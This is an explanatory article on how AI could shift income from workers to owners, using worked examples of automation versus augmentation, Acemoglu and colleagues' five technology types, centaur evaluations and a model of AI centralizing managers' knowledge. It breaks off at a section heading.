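# AI tools that concentrate wealth, and the design, policy and ownership arrangements that could prevent it

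## How the gains from a technology are divided between workers and owners

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that used to need human judgement, such as translating a contract, reading a scan or writing a computer program. Like earlier machines, it can raise the amount an economy produces per hour of work, but that does not determine who receives the extra income. Economists usually divide the recipients into workers, who are paid for their labour, and owners of the firms, machines, land and software used in production. Many people are both, but most live mainly on their pay.

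AI could widen inequality through a series of steps. Developers build tools that do workers' jobs instead of tools that help workers do more. Employers adopt them because they cost less than wages. The money saved on wages goes partly to the employer's shareholders and partly to the company that supplies the tool. The owners of both companies tend to be rich already, so they invest much of the money and their fortunes compound. Workers whom employers can do without have little bargaining power, first at work and eventually in politics, so they cannot claim the gains back. Any of these steps may fail to happen. For example, a tool meant to replace people may create work for others, or competition may force the supplier to sell it cheaply.

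### One firm, before and after

An imaginary translation agency takes in $1,000,000 a year and spends $100,000 of it on its office, electricity and other supplies. The remaining $900,000 is its value added, which the workers and the owner divide. Ten translators earn $70,000 each, or $700,000 in total, and the owner keeps $200,000 as profit. The labour share, the part of income that pays for work, is 78%, and the capital share, which goes to owners, is 22%. Economists use the same two terms for whole countries.

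A translator's job is made up of tasks such as reading the original, drafting, checking terms and dealing with the client. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson analyze work in terms of such tasks and attribute much of a worker's pay to the scarcity of the know-how they require. They compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both jobs involve preventing collisions, but almost anyone can learn the first in a few days, while the second takes years to learn. In the United States, crossing guards earn about $40,000 and air traffic controllers about $145,000. Workers and owners can both earn what economists call rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a worker, firm or asset in its present use. If the agency's translators earn $70,000 and could earn $50,000 in their next-best jobs, $20,000 of each salary is rent.

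Now the agency licenses an AI tool that drafts the translations, for $150,000 a year. This is automation, in which a machine or program takes over a task that people did. The agency keeps four people to check the drafts and pays them $50,000 each, because far more people can check translations than can produce them. Six translators have lost their jobs, and the other four have lost the economic rent in their wages. Wages come to $200,000 and profit to $550,000.

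| Thousands of dollars a year | Before | Tool replaces translators | Same tool, dearer licence | Tool extends translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Supplies | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI licence | 0 | 150 | 450 | 150 |
| Wages | 700 | 200 | 200 | 920 |
| Profit | 200 | 550 | 250 | 230 |
| Labour share of value added | 78% | 27% | 44% | 80% |

In the third column, the supplier has noticed how much the agency saves and has tripled its fee. The agency's labour share rises from 27% to 44%, although no worker earns more, because most of the gain has moved to the supplier's accounts. Any measure of a tool's effect on labour therefore has to include the supplier's profits.

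The table also assumes a fixed price for translation. If rival agencies buy the same tool and undercut one another, clients get part of the gain. Cheaper translation may also bring in enough extra orders for agencies to hire some people back. ITIF, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, relies on effects like these in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), which argues that a labour-saving technology should be judged by its effect on society rather than on a single firm or worker. That is a fair point about total output, but it leaves open how much of the benefit reaches people who have lost their main source of income. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that automation raises productivity and may raise some wages, but they hold that it always lowers labour's share of value added in the sector where it happens.

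The last column shows a different tool, sold at the same price, that lets the ten translators take on patents and medical files they would once have refused. Revenue rises, other agencies bid for people who can do such work, and pay goes up to $92,000. This is augmentation, in which a tool makes people better at work they still do. Profit also rises, from $200,000 to $230,000, but the capital share falls from 22% to 20%. Capital (here, software) complements labour when more of it lowers the capital share, as in this case, and substitutes for labour when more of it raises that share, as in the second column. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types and reserve the name "pro-worker" for those that make human skills and expertise more valuable.

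### Income, wealth and concentration

Income is what a person receives over a period, from work or property. Wealth, or net worth, is what a person owns at a given moment minus what they owe. The agency owner's profit is income, and the agency itself is wealth. The agency's value rises and falls with its profit. A buyer willing to pay ten times the yearly profit would have offered $2 million before the first tool arrived and $5.5 million after it.

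The Gini coefficient is the usual measure of how unequally a group shares income or wealth. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For income, it equals half the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by the average income. In a society made up of only the owner and the ten original translators, the replacing tool raises the Gini from 0.13 to 0.43, assuming the six who left found other work at $50,000. For comparison, Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of the US Income Distribution* (2026) puts the United States at 0.434 in 2022, after taxes and government transfers, while the advanced economies of Europe are closer to 0.3.

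Wealth is far more unequal than earnings from work. Working hours are limited, and a household that spends all it earns has an income but no wealth. Wealth can also fall below zero, build up over decades, produce income that the owner reinvests, and pass to heirs. The poorer half of the world's people receive less than 10% of income but own only 2% of wealth, according to World Inequality Report figures in the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*. Income from ownership is also very unequal. *Capitalization of the world* (Milanovic and Ranaldi, 2026) estimates its global Gini at 0.94 in 2020, on a scale where 1 means one person receives everything. That was down from 0.97 in 2000, but some 73% of people still received no more than $100 a year from interest, dividends, rents and private pensions combined. The split between labour and capital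 therefore matters for inequality among people, because a shift from wages to profits takes money from a kind of income nearly everyone has and adds it to one that few people have much of.

In the United States, the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026 and the bottom half held 2.3%, as Beren (2026) reports in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*. The same 1% owned about 51% of shares and investment funds, so roughly half of any general rise in share prices goes to them. The top 1%'s share of wealth is clearly high, but its trend is open to argument. The 32.5% is a record in the Federal Reserve's quarterly series, which starts in 1989. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* lists the central bank's household survey as one of two sources for that series. Using the survey alone, Kuhn and Ríos-Rull (2025)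 found in *Income and Wealth Inequality in the United States* that the top 1% held 35% in 2022, down from 39% in 2016, because rising house prices had lifted the middle class. There is also some turnover at the top, and the quarterly data count whoever is in the top group at the time rather than following the same families, as the economist Eric Zwick pointed out to Osmonbekov (2026) for *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*.

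Concentration among households is different from concentration among firms. One giant AI supplier could belong to millions of people through their pension funds, and ten thousand small translation agencies could belong to a few families. *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson and Unger, 2023) treats the two separately and sketches a better and a worse future for each. Among people, AI might replace many kinds of labour and push wages down, or it might help the least experienced workers most, as an AI assistant did in a study of 5,000 customer-service workers. Among firms, the cost of building large models (over $100 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023) might shut out all but the biggest companies, or free open-source models might give small firms the same technology. A remedy for one problem may not fix the other, since breaking up a dominant supplier,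 for example, does not by itself spread its shares among more people.

### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay by the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson, is the best-known statement of the whole scenario. The title refers to the "imitation game" that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a test of machine intelligence. A machine would pass if it answered questions so well that nobody could tell it from a human. Brynjolfsson criticizes researchers for making imitation the goal.

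Brynjolfsson's argument is based on bargaining power. A translator who asks for a raise is in effect threatening to leave, and the threat works only if the agency would lose business. Once a program can do the same work, the agency loses nothing. Brynjolfsson draws on incomplete contracts theory, which studies what happens when no contract can cover every eventuality. According to the theory, whoever controls an asset the business cannot do without gets a higher income and a say in decisions. For most of history that asset was knowledge in workers' heads, which no employer could buy outright or take away. When knowledge is in software, its owner can sell it, copy it or collect it in one place.

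A tool that complements workers preserves their bargaining power, because production still depends on them. An employer will pay more for someone who can drive a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and air travel grew so much that airlines hired more pilots. Brynjolfsson argues that this kind of augmentation has mattered more than automation for most of the past two centuries, during which hourly wages have risen more than tenfold. Augmentation also creates more value than automation. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job they knew of, they would have had endless leisure and free clay pots, but their health would still have been far worse than ours.

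The outcome is a trap for political reasons. Under full automation, when machines can do all work and labour no longer limits production, a government could still share the proceeds widely. But the recipients would have no means of resisting if those in control of the technology later decided to keep more. Brynjolfsson cites the precedent of free trade, which economists recommended on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners did not do so once they had gained power.

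The historical evidence is the weaker part of the case because, as Brynjolfsson concedes, two centuries of tools that needed an operator are a poor guide to tools that do not. The newer *AI Changed Work Forever in 2025* (2026), also by Brynjolfsson, restates the argument for AI agents, programs that carry out long series of steps on their own. When carrying out a task costs little, value moves to whatever else the task needs, which Brynjolfsson takes to be asking the right question and evaluating the result. That protects workers for as long as people do both better than machines.

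### Whose task does the machine take?

In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), the University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that the distinction between imitating people and complementing them is the wrong one to draw, because automating one person's task can open work to another. Their clearest example is digital maps. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets for a test called the Knowledge. Phones now give anyone the same skill. Taxi drivers' wages have fallen, while many people who could drive but not navigate can now enter the trade. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times that number drove for Uber.

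In the model, a firm needs two tasks done. Only skilled workers can do task 1 well, but anybody can do task 2. With illustrative numbers, a skilled worker who does both tasks produces $100 of output a day and could earn $60 elsewhere, so the daily wage falls between the two, and any pay above $60 is rent. Unskilled workers are not worth hiring and earn $60 elsewhere. Then an AI tool takes over task 1, and every worker, skilled or not, spends the whole day on task 2. Some output is lost because one person no longer does both tasks, but each worker and the tool together still produce $120 a day, of which the tool costs $30. If firms compete for staff, the worker gets the remaining $90. A skilled worker who used to earn the full $100 is worse off. But if there are two unskilled workers for each skilled one, total daily pay in the trade for each skilled worker rises from at most $100 to $270,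 and everybody earns the same.

If the model has no unskilled workers, the trap returns. Output after paying for the tool would be $90 a head, compared with $100 without it, so the tool is not worth adopting. It still lowers pay, because an employer who could hire at $60 and use the tool would clear $30, and will therefore refuse to pay a skilled worker more than $70.

Agrawal and colleagues add that technologies that extended human abilities have often widened the pay gap. Computers and the internet did things no clerk could do, and they raised the earnings of educated people while displacing bookkeepers and office staff. Acemoglu and colleagues class tools that spread expertise as ambiguous for workers because they hurt those who already have it. In *WTF is pro worker AI*, Gans, one of Agrawal's co-authors, has since replied that schooling does the same. He argues that literacy stopped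 earning a wage premium once everyone could read, yet nobody thinks universal education was bad for workers.

This argument is a good answer to the claim that imitation itself does the damage, but a weaker answer to the scenario as a whole. The model takes the tool's price as given. In the example, the tool costs $25 for each $100 of output, but a supplier without rivals could charge $50, which would return every worker to $60 and leave the supplier with the rest. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to do this. The model also assumes that only people can do task 2. If the machine can do it too, automating the skilled task opens no new work to anyone.

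### Design, policy and ownership

Proposals to prevent the scenario intervene at different points, through design, policy or ownership. Developers and employers could build and choose tools that keep human skill necessary. Governments can use taxes, research funding, competition law and labour rules to change which technologies firms develop (economists call this steering), or they can tax the gains afterwards and pay them out. Ownership could also change, for instance through a public wealth fund that holds shares on behalf of a whole population and may pay its members a dividend, so that people receive part of the capital share whether or not anyone still needs their work.

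## How a tool's design decides whether workers stay needed

The two AI tools that the imaginary translation agency could buy cost the same, but one made most of the translators unnecessary and the other raised their pay. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a similar case with three imagined tools for aircraft mechanics. About 161,000 people in the United States did this work in 2024, for median pay of $79,000. Mechanics need vocational training and must pass federal exams to become certified. Airlines want reliable, cheap maintenance, and all three tools would help with that.

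The Aviation Maintenance Automator is a set of cameras, microphones and heat sensors mounted on a hard hat. It guides anybody who can use a screwdriver through an inspection or a repair. Airlines would no longer need to pay for training and experience, so mechanics' pay would fall even if cheaper maintenance led airlines to hire more people. In the long term, the developers aim to replace the wearer with a robot.

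The AMT Assistant is for aircraft mechanics who already know the trade. They upload photographs, test data and notes, and the software suggests further tests, recommends repairs and fills in the paperwork. This lets mechanics take on rarer and more complicated faults, but it also lets junior mechanics do work that airlines used to reserve for senior ones, which may hold down senior mechanics' pay. AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, first in simulations and then with advice on the job. Almost nobody does that work yet, so the newcomers have few existing workers to undercut.

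### Five types of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five types of technology. All five raise productivity, but they differ in how they affect labour's share of income and the value of expertise, the know-how a task requires.

| Type | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
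| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| New tasks | Fibre-optic networks | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | Pulse oximeter | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |

A faster cable stripper may help electricians, but if they install twice as much cable in a day and the price of installation falls by more than half, they earn less than before. The pulse oximeter, a device that reads the oxygen level in a patient's blood, has mixed effects on workers for a different reason. Hospitals used to need one person to draw blood, another to analyze it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Now a medical technician can do the whole job, which helps the technician but makes the others' know-how less scarce.

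Automation harms workers most when it takes over the part of a job that needs expertise. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing. They resisted AI, including through a long strike in 2023, because it threatened to take over the storytelling that studios pay them for.

New tasks have historically made up for much of this loss. More than six in ten workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks do not always bring well-paid or secure jobs. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery. Almost anyone could learn them quickly, so the pay was low, and automation now threatens many of them. New tasks may also go to people other than those who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mainly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was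 in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required a degree.

Most real tools combine several types, and the employer's intentions matter as well as the developer's. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that advises cleaners on products and techniques and checks their finished work. They suspect that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They consider Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker because its makers want to support workers' independence, but concede that employers might find it more profitable to use it for surveillance.

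### How much output must grow before wages rise

The link between automation and the labour share comes from a model that Acemoglu developed with the economist Pascual Restrepo. In its simplest form, producing anything takes many equally important tasks. Machines do a share A of the tasks and people do the rest. If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, each spread evenly over its own tasks, output Y is

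Y = (K/A)^A × (L/(1−A))^(1−A)

When firms compete for workers, the wage equals the output added by one more unit of labour, which in this formula is (1−A) × Y/L. Multiplying by L gives total wages of (1−A) × Y, so labour's share of output is 1−A.

Suppose a wave of new tools raises A from 0.4 to 0.5, which lowers the labour share from 60% to 50%. Total wages were 0.6 times the old output and are now 0.5 times the new output, so they rise only if output grows by more than 20%.

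Whether it grows that much depends on how plentiful the machines are. One unit of capital here means the amount that does as much of a task as one unit of labour. With two units of capital per unit of labour, the change in A raises output by 9% and lowers wages by 9%. With ten units, output rises by 28% and wages rise by 7%. Wages break even at about five units. Automation can therefore benefit a country while reducing its workers' pay, and the risk is greatest when the machines save only a little. Higher profits may later pay for more machines, which would raise wages, but the labour share would stay at 50%.

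The other types of technology fit the same formula, except expertise-levelling, because the formula has only one kind of worker. Tools that make people faster act like an increase in L, and better machines act like an increase in K. Both raise output without changing A. New tasks for people lower A. If they bring it back from 0.5 to 0.4 and output does not fall, wages rise by at least 20%.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

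Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model an economy in which each person has a knowledge level between 0 and 1 and each job involves a problem of unpredictable difficulty. A person with knowledge of 0.6 can solve 60% of the problems. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, but each question uses some of the adviser's time. Firms therefore give routine jobs to people who know less and save experts for the problems those workers can't solve. If one question takes half of an expert's available time, the expert can support two complete beginners, or 13 workers who can each solve 85% of problems unaided.

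In the model, AI consists of agents that all have the same knowledge and run on rented computing power. Autonomous agents can do jobs themselves or advise people, while non-autonomous agents can only advise. Computing power is plentiful, so there are more agents than people can work with.

The difference matters most to a complete beginner. Suppose the AI's knowledge is 0.85 and a question again takes half an agent's time. With the AI's advice, the beginner completes 85% of jobs and produces 0.85. If the AI is autonomous, an agent could produce 0.85 by itself, so renting half its time costs 0.425 and the beginner earns the remaining 0.425. If the AI can only advise, there is more of it than anyone can use, so its rental price drops to zero and the beginner keeps the full 0.85.

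The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI, which gives each of them low-cost agents that rarely need help. Non-autonomous AI provides no such agents and competes with the experts as an adviser. In the model, experts gain from autonomous AI as long as it cannot solve every problem. The least knowledgeable people gain from it only if it is good enough, because a mediocre autonomous AI competes with them for routine jobs and draws the best human advisers away to supervise machines.

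Limiting autonomy lowers total output, because agents that could have been producing something sit idle. This idle capacity makes the advice free and means that all income goes to labour, whereas under autonomous AI the owners of computing power collect 0.85 for every agent. A government that restricted autonomy would therefore give up output in exchange for a more equal distribution and a higher labour share.

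Two assumptions make this trade look better for workers than it might be in practice. The first, which the model by Agrawal and colleagues shares, is that no supplier uses market power to take the gains. The second is that there are always more jobs than people and machines can do, so nobody is unemployed.

Ide and Talamàs use the distinction between AI that advises workers and AI agents that do the work themselves to explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. Several experiments found that AI helps the least skilled workers most, but those experiments tested tools that only give advice, so the results are a poor guide to what happens when firms deploy agents.

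### Whether spreading expertise counts against workers

An AI adviser that lifts beginners towards the level of experts is an expertise-levelling technology. Gans compares such tools with universal education and argues that they are rated ambiguous because of how pro-worker AI is defined. Under that definition, a technology must both expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but expanding what workers can do makes expertise less scarce, which tends to lower its value. Gans accepts that workers' total income could fall as a result, just as an industry's profits fall when competition replaces a monopoly.

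Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in the caveats to their definition. They say that technologies outside the pro-worker category can still be good for society, and they acknowledge that levelling tools open better jobs to people who were shut out of them. They also foresee that in a few years AMT Liftoff's first trainees will be established spacecraft mechanics, and an improved version of the tool will bring in competitors for them. They say this worries them less, since most people dislike competition in practice. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to the AMT Assistant, which they criticize for exposing senior mechanics to competition from junior ones. So they don't object to spreading skills, but it is unclear whose expertise their definition is meant to protect.

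Gans's comparison of levelling tools with schools leaves out where the know-how ends up. A school puts it into people, who take it with them from job to job. In the task model, L becomes more productive and A stays the same. A pulse oximeter holds some of the know-how itself and does work that a laboratory technician used to do, so A may rise. A levelling tool can therefore shift income from labour to capital, which schooling does not do, and the size of the shift depends on the tool's design. Mechanics who use the AMT Assistant become experts faster, whereas someone who follows the Automator's instructions may learn very little.

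Gans also points out that it is hard to predict which type a tool will be. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of software that shows a teacher what each pupil is struggling with. They expect it to make teachers' skills more valuable, and perhaps to lead schools to hire more teachers. Gans replies that it might instead let more people teach effectively, which would make it a levelling tool.

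### What happens when people work with AI

The clearest field evidence of a tool that keeps workers needed and raises their pay comes from food delivery in China. Riders often have to phone a customer to get through the gate of a housing complex or find the right door, which is difficult for riders who are deaf or hard of hearing. In mid-2022 one of the country's two main delivery platforms introduced a tool that makes these calls. The rider chooses a standard message or types one, and an AI voice reads it to the customer.

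Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Inclusive Work*, compared these riders with riders who had no disability, before and after the tool arrived. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of changes that affected both groups equally. The study included more than 10,000 deaf riders, according to the news outlet Shine.

Chen and Hoffman gave the main figures in an interview for the Hoover Institution (2026). Before the tool, the platform paid everyone the same rate per delivery, but deaf and hard-of-hearing riders earned 10% less per hour. They were slower at the customer's end and received over 30% more bad ratings, each of which carried a fine. The tool closed about three-quarters of the speed gap at that last stage, two-thirds of the gap in bad ratings and one-third of the hourly pay gap. Riders with more severe hearing loss gained more. The platform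 also gained, because deaf and hard-of-hearing riders already worked longer hours and quit less often than others, and the tool widened both differences. The figures may still change, since the National Bureau of Economic Research lists its version of the paper as awaiting an update.

Acemoglu and colleagues classify this tool as pro-worker AI. By their own criteria it is closer to levelling, since delivering food was not a new task and other riders now face stronger competition. The tool automated the phone call, but the rider still had to carry the food to the door. With the call no longer an obstacle, the rest of the rider's work became worth more.

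Laboratory experiments allow a more direct test of whether people are still needed, because researchers can also measure how well the AI does alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together from many studies. Most of the AI systems were older kinds that did not generate text or images. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

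Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier study, and measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average performer to about the 70th percentile, compared with 0.64 in the 2024 study. But people with AI fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 study.

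The second comparison bears directly on whether workers stay needed, because where the AI alone does better than the pair, an employer can get better results by removing the person. However, the evidence for it is weaker. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI working alone, and results vary widely between experiments. Choosing whichever side scored higher after the fact also gives the solo performer a small advantage, because some high scores are luck. On the other hand, all the papers had passed peer review, which takes time, so many tested models weaker than those now in use.

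Vaccaro and colleagues also examined when the combination of person and AI does better. People gained most from AI on tasks where the AI alone outperformed the person alone, which are also the tasks where the person was easiest to replace. Pairs in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work did better than others by both measures. These patterns come from comparing different experiments, so they suggest designs to try but do not establish causes.

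In some experiments, a person and an AI working together have done better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants made stock decisions after seeing a conventional optimization program's recommendation. Some also had advice from a language model that had seen the same recommendation. The researchers also tested the model without a person. Averaged over three versions of the task, people with the model's advice scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the better of the other two arrangements, which scored 0.484. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001).

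### Testing AI together with its users

Developers usually measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a model does by itself, often with the goal of beating human performance. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that benchmarks guide research, so testing AI without people encourages developers to build AI that works without people. They propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together.

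The scoring method in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* borrows from the economics of production. It models the performance of a person and an AI working together as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes the person spends. Testers run the task with the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, then estimate how much one more minute of human time adds to performance.

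Suppose a person alone scores 60, the AI alone scores 80, and together they score 85 after 30 minutes of the person's time. The seller can truthfully advertise that the tool raises its user's score by 25 points, but the employer pays for half an hour of work that adds only five points to what the AI scores alone. So a high joint score isn't enough to show that a tool keeps people needed. The value of an extra minute of human work is a more useful measure, and it corresponds to the wage in the task model.

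In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) also propose measuring whether users learn anything, trust the AI when they should, and still feel in control. They cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI system as accurate as possible on its own could make the person and the AI together less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong.

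One suggested first trial would give programmers real problems from open-source software projects. Some would work alone and others with AI, either in real time or by handing work back and forth, and the AI would also attempt the problems by itself. Researchers would record how many problems each arrangement solved, how quickly, and how often people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. Testing the programmers without AI before and after the trial would show whether their own skills had improved.

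The main objection to testing with real people is cost. Developers can run an ordinary benchmark quickly and cheaply, but recruiting people takes time, and their skill and motivation vary. Kulveit and colleagues would use ordinary benchmarks for basic screening, AI-simulated users for quick checks during development, and studies with real people only for products nearly ready for release. They admit that simulated users probably underrepresent tiredness, bias and the variety of real people. Progress so far is modest, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its own centaur evaluations as still in preparation.

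A benchmark's choice of tasks can also determine its result in advance. *CentaurEval* (2025), a programming benchmark for people working with AI, consists of problems that a person and an AI solve better together than either does alone. The problems combine reasoning that was difficult for models at the time with repetitive work that is slow by hand. This makes the benchmark useful for comparing programmers' tools, but it cannot measure how much real programming still needs a person, and its problems will stop needing one as models improve. Even a well-designed benchmark works only if it influences what developers build, and they may care more about what employers want to buy.

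### How long people stay useful to the machine

Acemoglu and colleagues base much of their case on reliability. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, since nobody would put up with a spreadsheet that made up numbers, while a tool that helps an expert can be useful despite many faults because the expert can notice them. They conclude that AI will usually be more effective as a collaborator than as a replacement. Writing in February 2026, they considered artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a distant prospect.

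By late 2026 AI agents could do much more on their own than this argument assumes. Ide and Talamàs quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2024 described future systems that would take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would. In software, agents now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example from research. A conventional meta-analysis takes months of searching, reading and copying out numbers. For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 papers for full review and extracted results from the 420 that qualified. Vaccaro and colleagues designed the procedure and checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on a different family of models then checked a larger sample.

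They warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics, and that their own checks were small. They had not come close to proving the system flawless, but still found it good enough to use. "Nearly flawless" therefore seems too high a bar for automation. An employer will compare the machine's mistakes and cost with those of the people it would replace, and perhaps pay for some checking. High stakes do not rule out automation either. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves report that driverless taxis are spreading across American cities, and expect them to become safer than taxis with drivers.

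In *AutoAnalysis*, people chose the question, set the rules and audited the results, while the agents did the screening and data entry that research assistants often do. This fits Ide and Talamàs's prediction that the most knowledgeable people gain most from autonomous AI. In their model, even those people lose once AI can solve every problem.

Physical work may stay with people for longer because robots lag behind software, but this protects jobs better than it protects pay. An airline that used the Aviation Maintenance Automator would still need people to do the physical work, but it could hire almost anyone to do it. New tasks don't protect workers permanently either, because an AI system that could teach spacecraft repair and advise on it during the job would already have much of the expertise that is supposed to make the mechanic valuable.

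Acemoglu and colleagues reply that nobody knows when general AI will arrive, and that it would be foolish to stop investing in people's skills on the assumption that it will be soon. This argument is stronger for tools that help workers quickly. The delivery platform's calling tool helped riders almost immediately, so it would have been worth building even if robots had replaced the riders a few years later. Mechanics in AMT Liftoff spend time learning a new trade, so they come out ahead only if spacecraft firms need them for long enough afterwards. Repeating a centaur evaluation with each new model would give some warning. If an extra minute of a trained person's time adds less with every release, the training is a worse investment than it looks from today's wages.

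## How AI moves workers' knowledge and decisions to the firm

AI tools often get workers' expertise from the workers themselves. Engineers at the electrical company Schneider Electric used to read sensor data from clients' factories and write reports recommending repairs. The company then trained an AI tool on those reports. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the tool now drafts the recommendations, and engineers who use it reportedly finish in half the time. The company still needs the engineers to correct the drafts, but know-how that only they used to have is now also in software that Schneider owns.

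Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that transfers like this change who can most efficiently make decisions and own assets. They start from a 1945 essay in which the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planning board could get the information it would need to run an economy well. He was answering socialist economists who thought a board with enough information could do so. A shopkeeper knows which truck is going home half empty and what stock is left in the back room, and most of this changes before anyone could write it down and send it. Decisions therefore have to stay with the people on the spot. Even if all the reports arrived, no planner could absorb them, because conscious reasoning handles only about 60 bits of information a second by some estimates.

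AI weakens both obstacles. It makes written records searchable, and it learns tacit knowledge, the skills people have but can't fully explain, from recordings of them at work. It also finds patterns nobody knew about, for instance in card fraud. A model can read thousands of pages at once and look up more as needed, so it can keep track of far more shops than a manager at headquarters could.

### The café model

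Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model uses the same theory of incomplete contracts as the Turing Trap. In a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers, for example, each of the three decides how much effort to put into things like learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and no contract can specify that effort. They then divide the income according to what each contributes, averaged over every order in which the three could have joined the business. A manager joins before headquarters in half of these orders, and the managers can't team up without headquarters, so each manager receives half of what he or she could earn alone. Each also receives a sixth of what he or she adds when working only with headquarters, and a third of what he or she adds when the other two have already joined.

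Suppose a month spent learning local tastes adds $600 to a café's income if the manager works with headquarters, and $400 if the manager owns the café and works alone. A manager who owns the café can expect to keep 600/3 + 600/6 + 400/2 = $500. If headquarters owns the café, a manager working alone has no ovens, so the last term disappears and the reward falls to $300. A manager whose effort costs $400 will then not spend the month learning, although the business would have gained $600. Headquarters gains nothing to offset this loss, because a café is useless to it without the manager's knowledge. Local ownership is therefore better, as Hayek's argument implies.

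Now suppose AI records what the manager knows. Headquarters can own the knowledge along with the ovens and run the cafés as one system. Let λ be the factor by which this coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of that value the manager could achieve alone (two-thirds in the example). Central ownership turns the 1/6 term into λ/6, while local ownership adds α/2. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

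λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

In the example, coordination would have to triple the value of the manager's effort. If the manager could achieve only a tenth of it alone, a 30% improvement would be enough. Central ownership may still be better below this threshold, because it also encourages headquarters to invest more.

The second version of the model has N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only K. The condition becomes

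λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.1, a headquarters needs a λ of 5.5 if it can follow 20 of them, and 1.1 if it uses AI to follow all 100.

These conditions compare total output but not pay. Most employees never owned the ovens, so the important change for them is the loss of exclusive knowledge. If a single manager and the headquarters that owns the café have $100,000 to divide, and neither can earn anything without the other, the same rule gives them $50,000 each. If headquarters could use the recorded knowledge to earn $80,000 with a novice in charge, the manager adds only $20,000 and receives half of that, or $10,000. The manager also has less reason to learn the trade, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the same of workers generally.

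### Early evidence

If the model is right, AI should lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find that signs of all three appeared in retailing long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of the cookie chain Mrs. Fields told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff came to decide what each shop stocked.

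Retailers with fewer than 100 employees saw their share of US retail spending fall from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Across the US private sector, the share of sales going to the four largest firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Companies that invest more in information technology have grown larger, mostly in sales rather than in staff.

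This fits the predictions but is weak evidence about AI. Most of the figures are from before AI, and chains also grow for other reasons, such as cheap finance for buying small competitors. The evidence that local managers lost their freedom comes mainly from two companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite a direct trial in which Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small shop. The shop made no profit, but the trial was in 2025 and models have improved a great deal since.

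### How AI could spread decisions out

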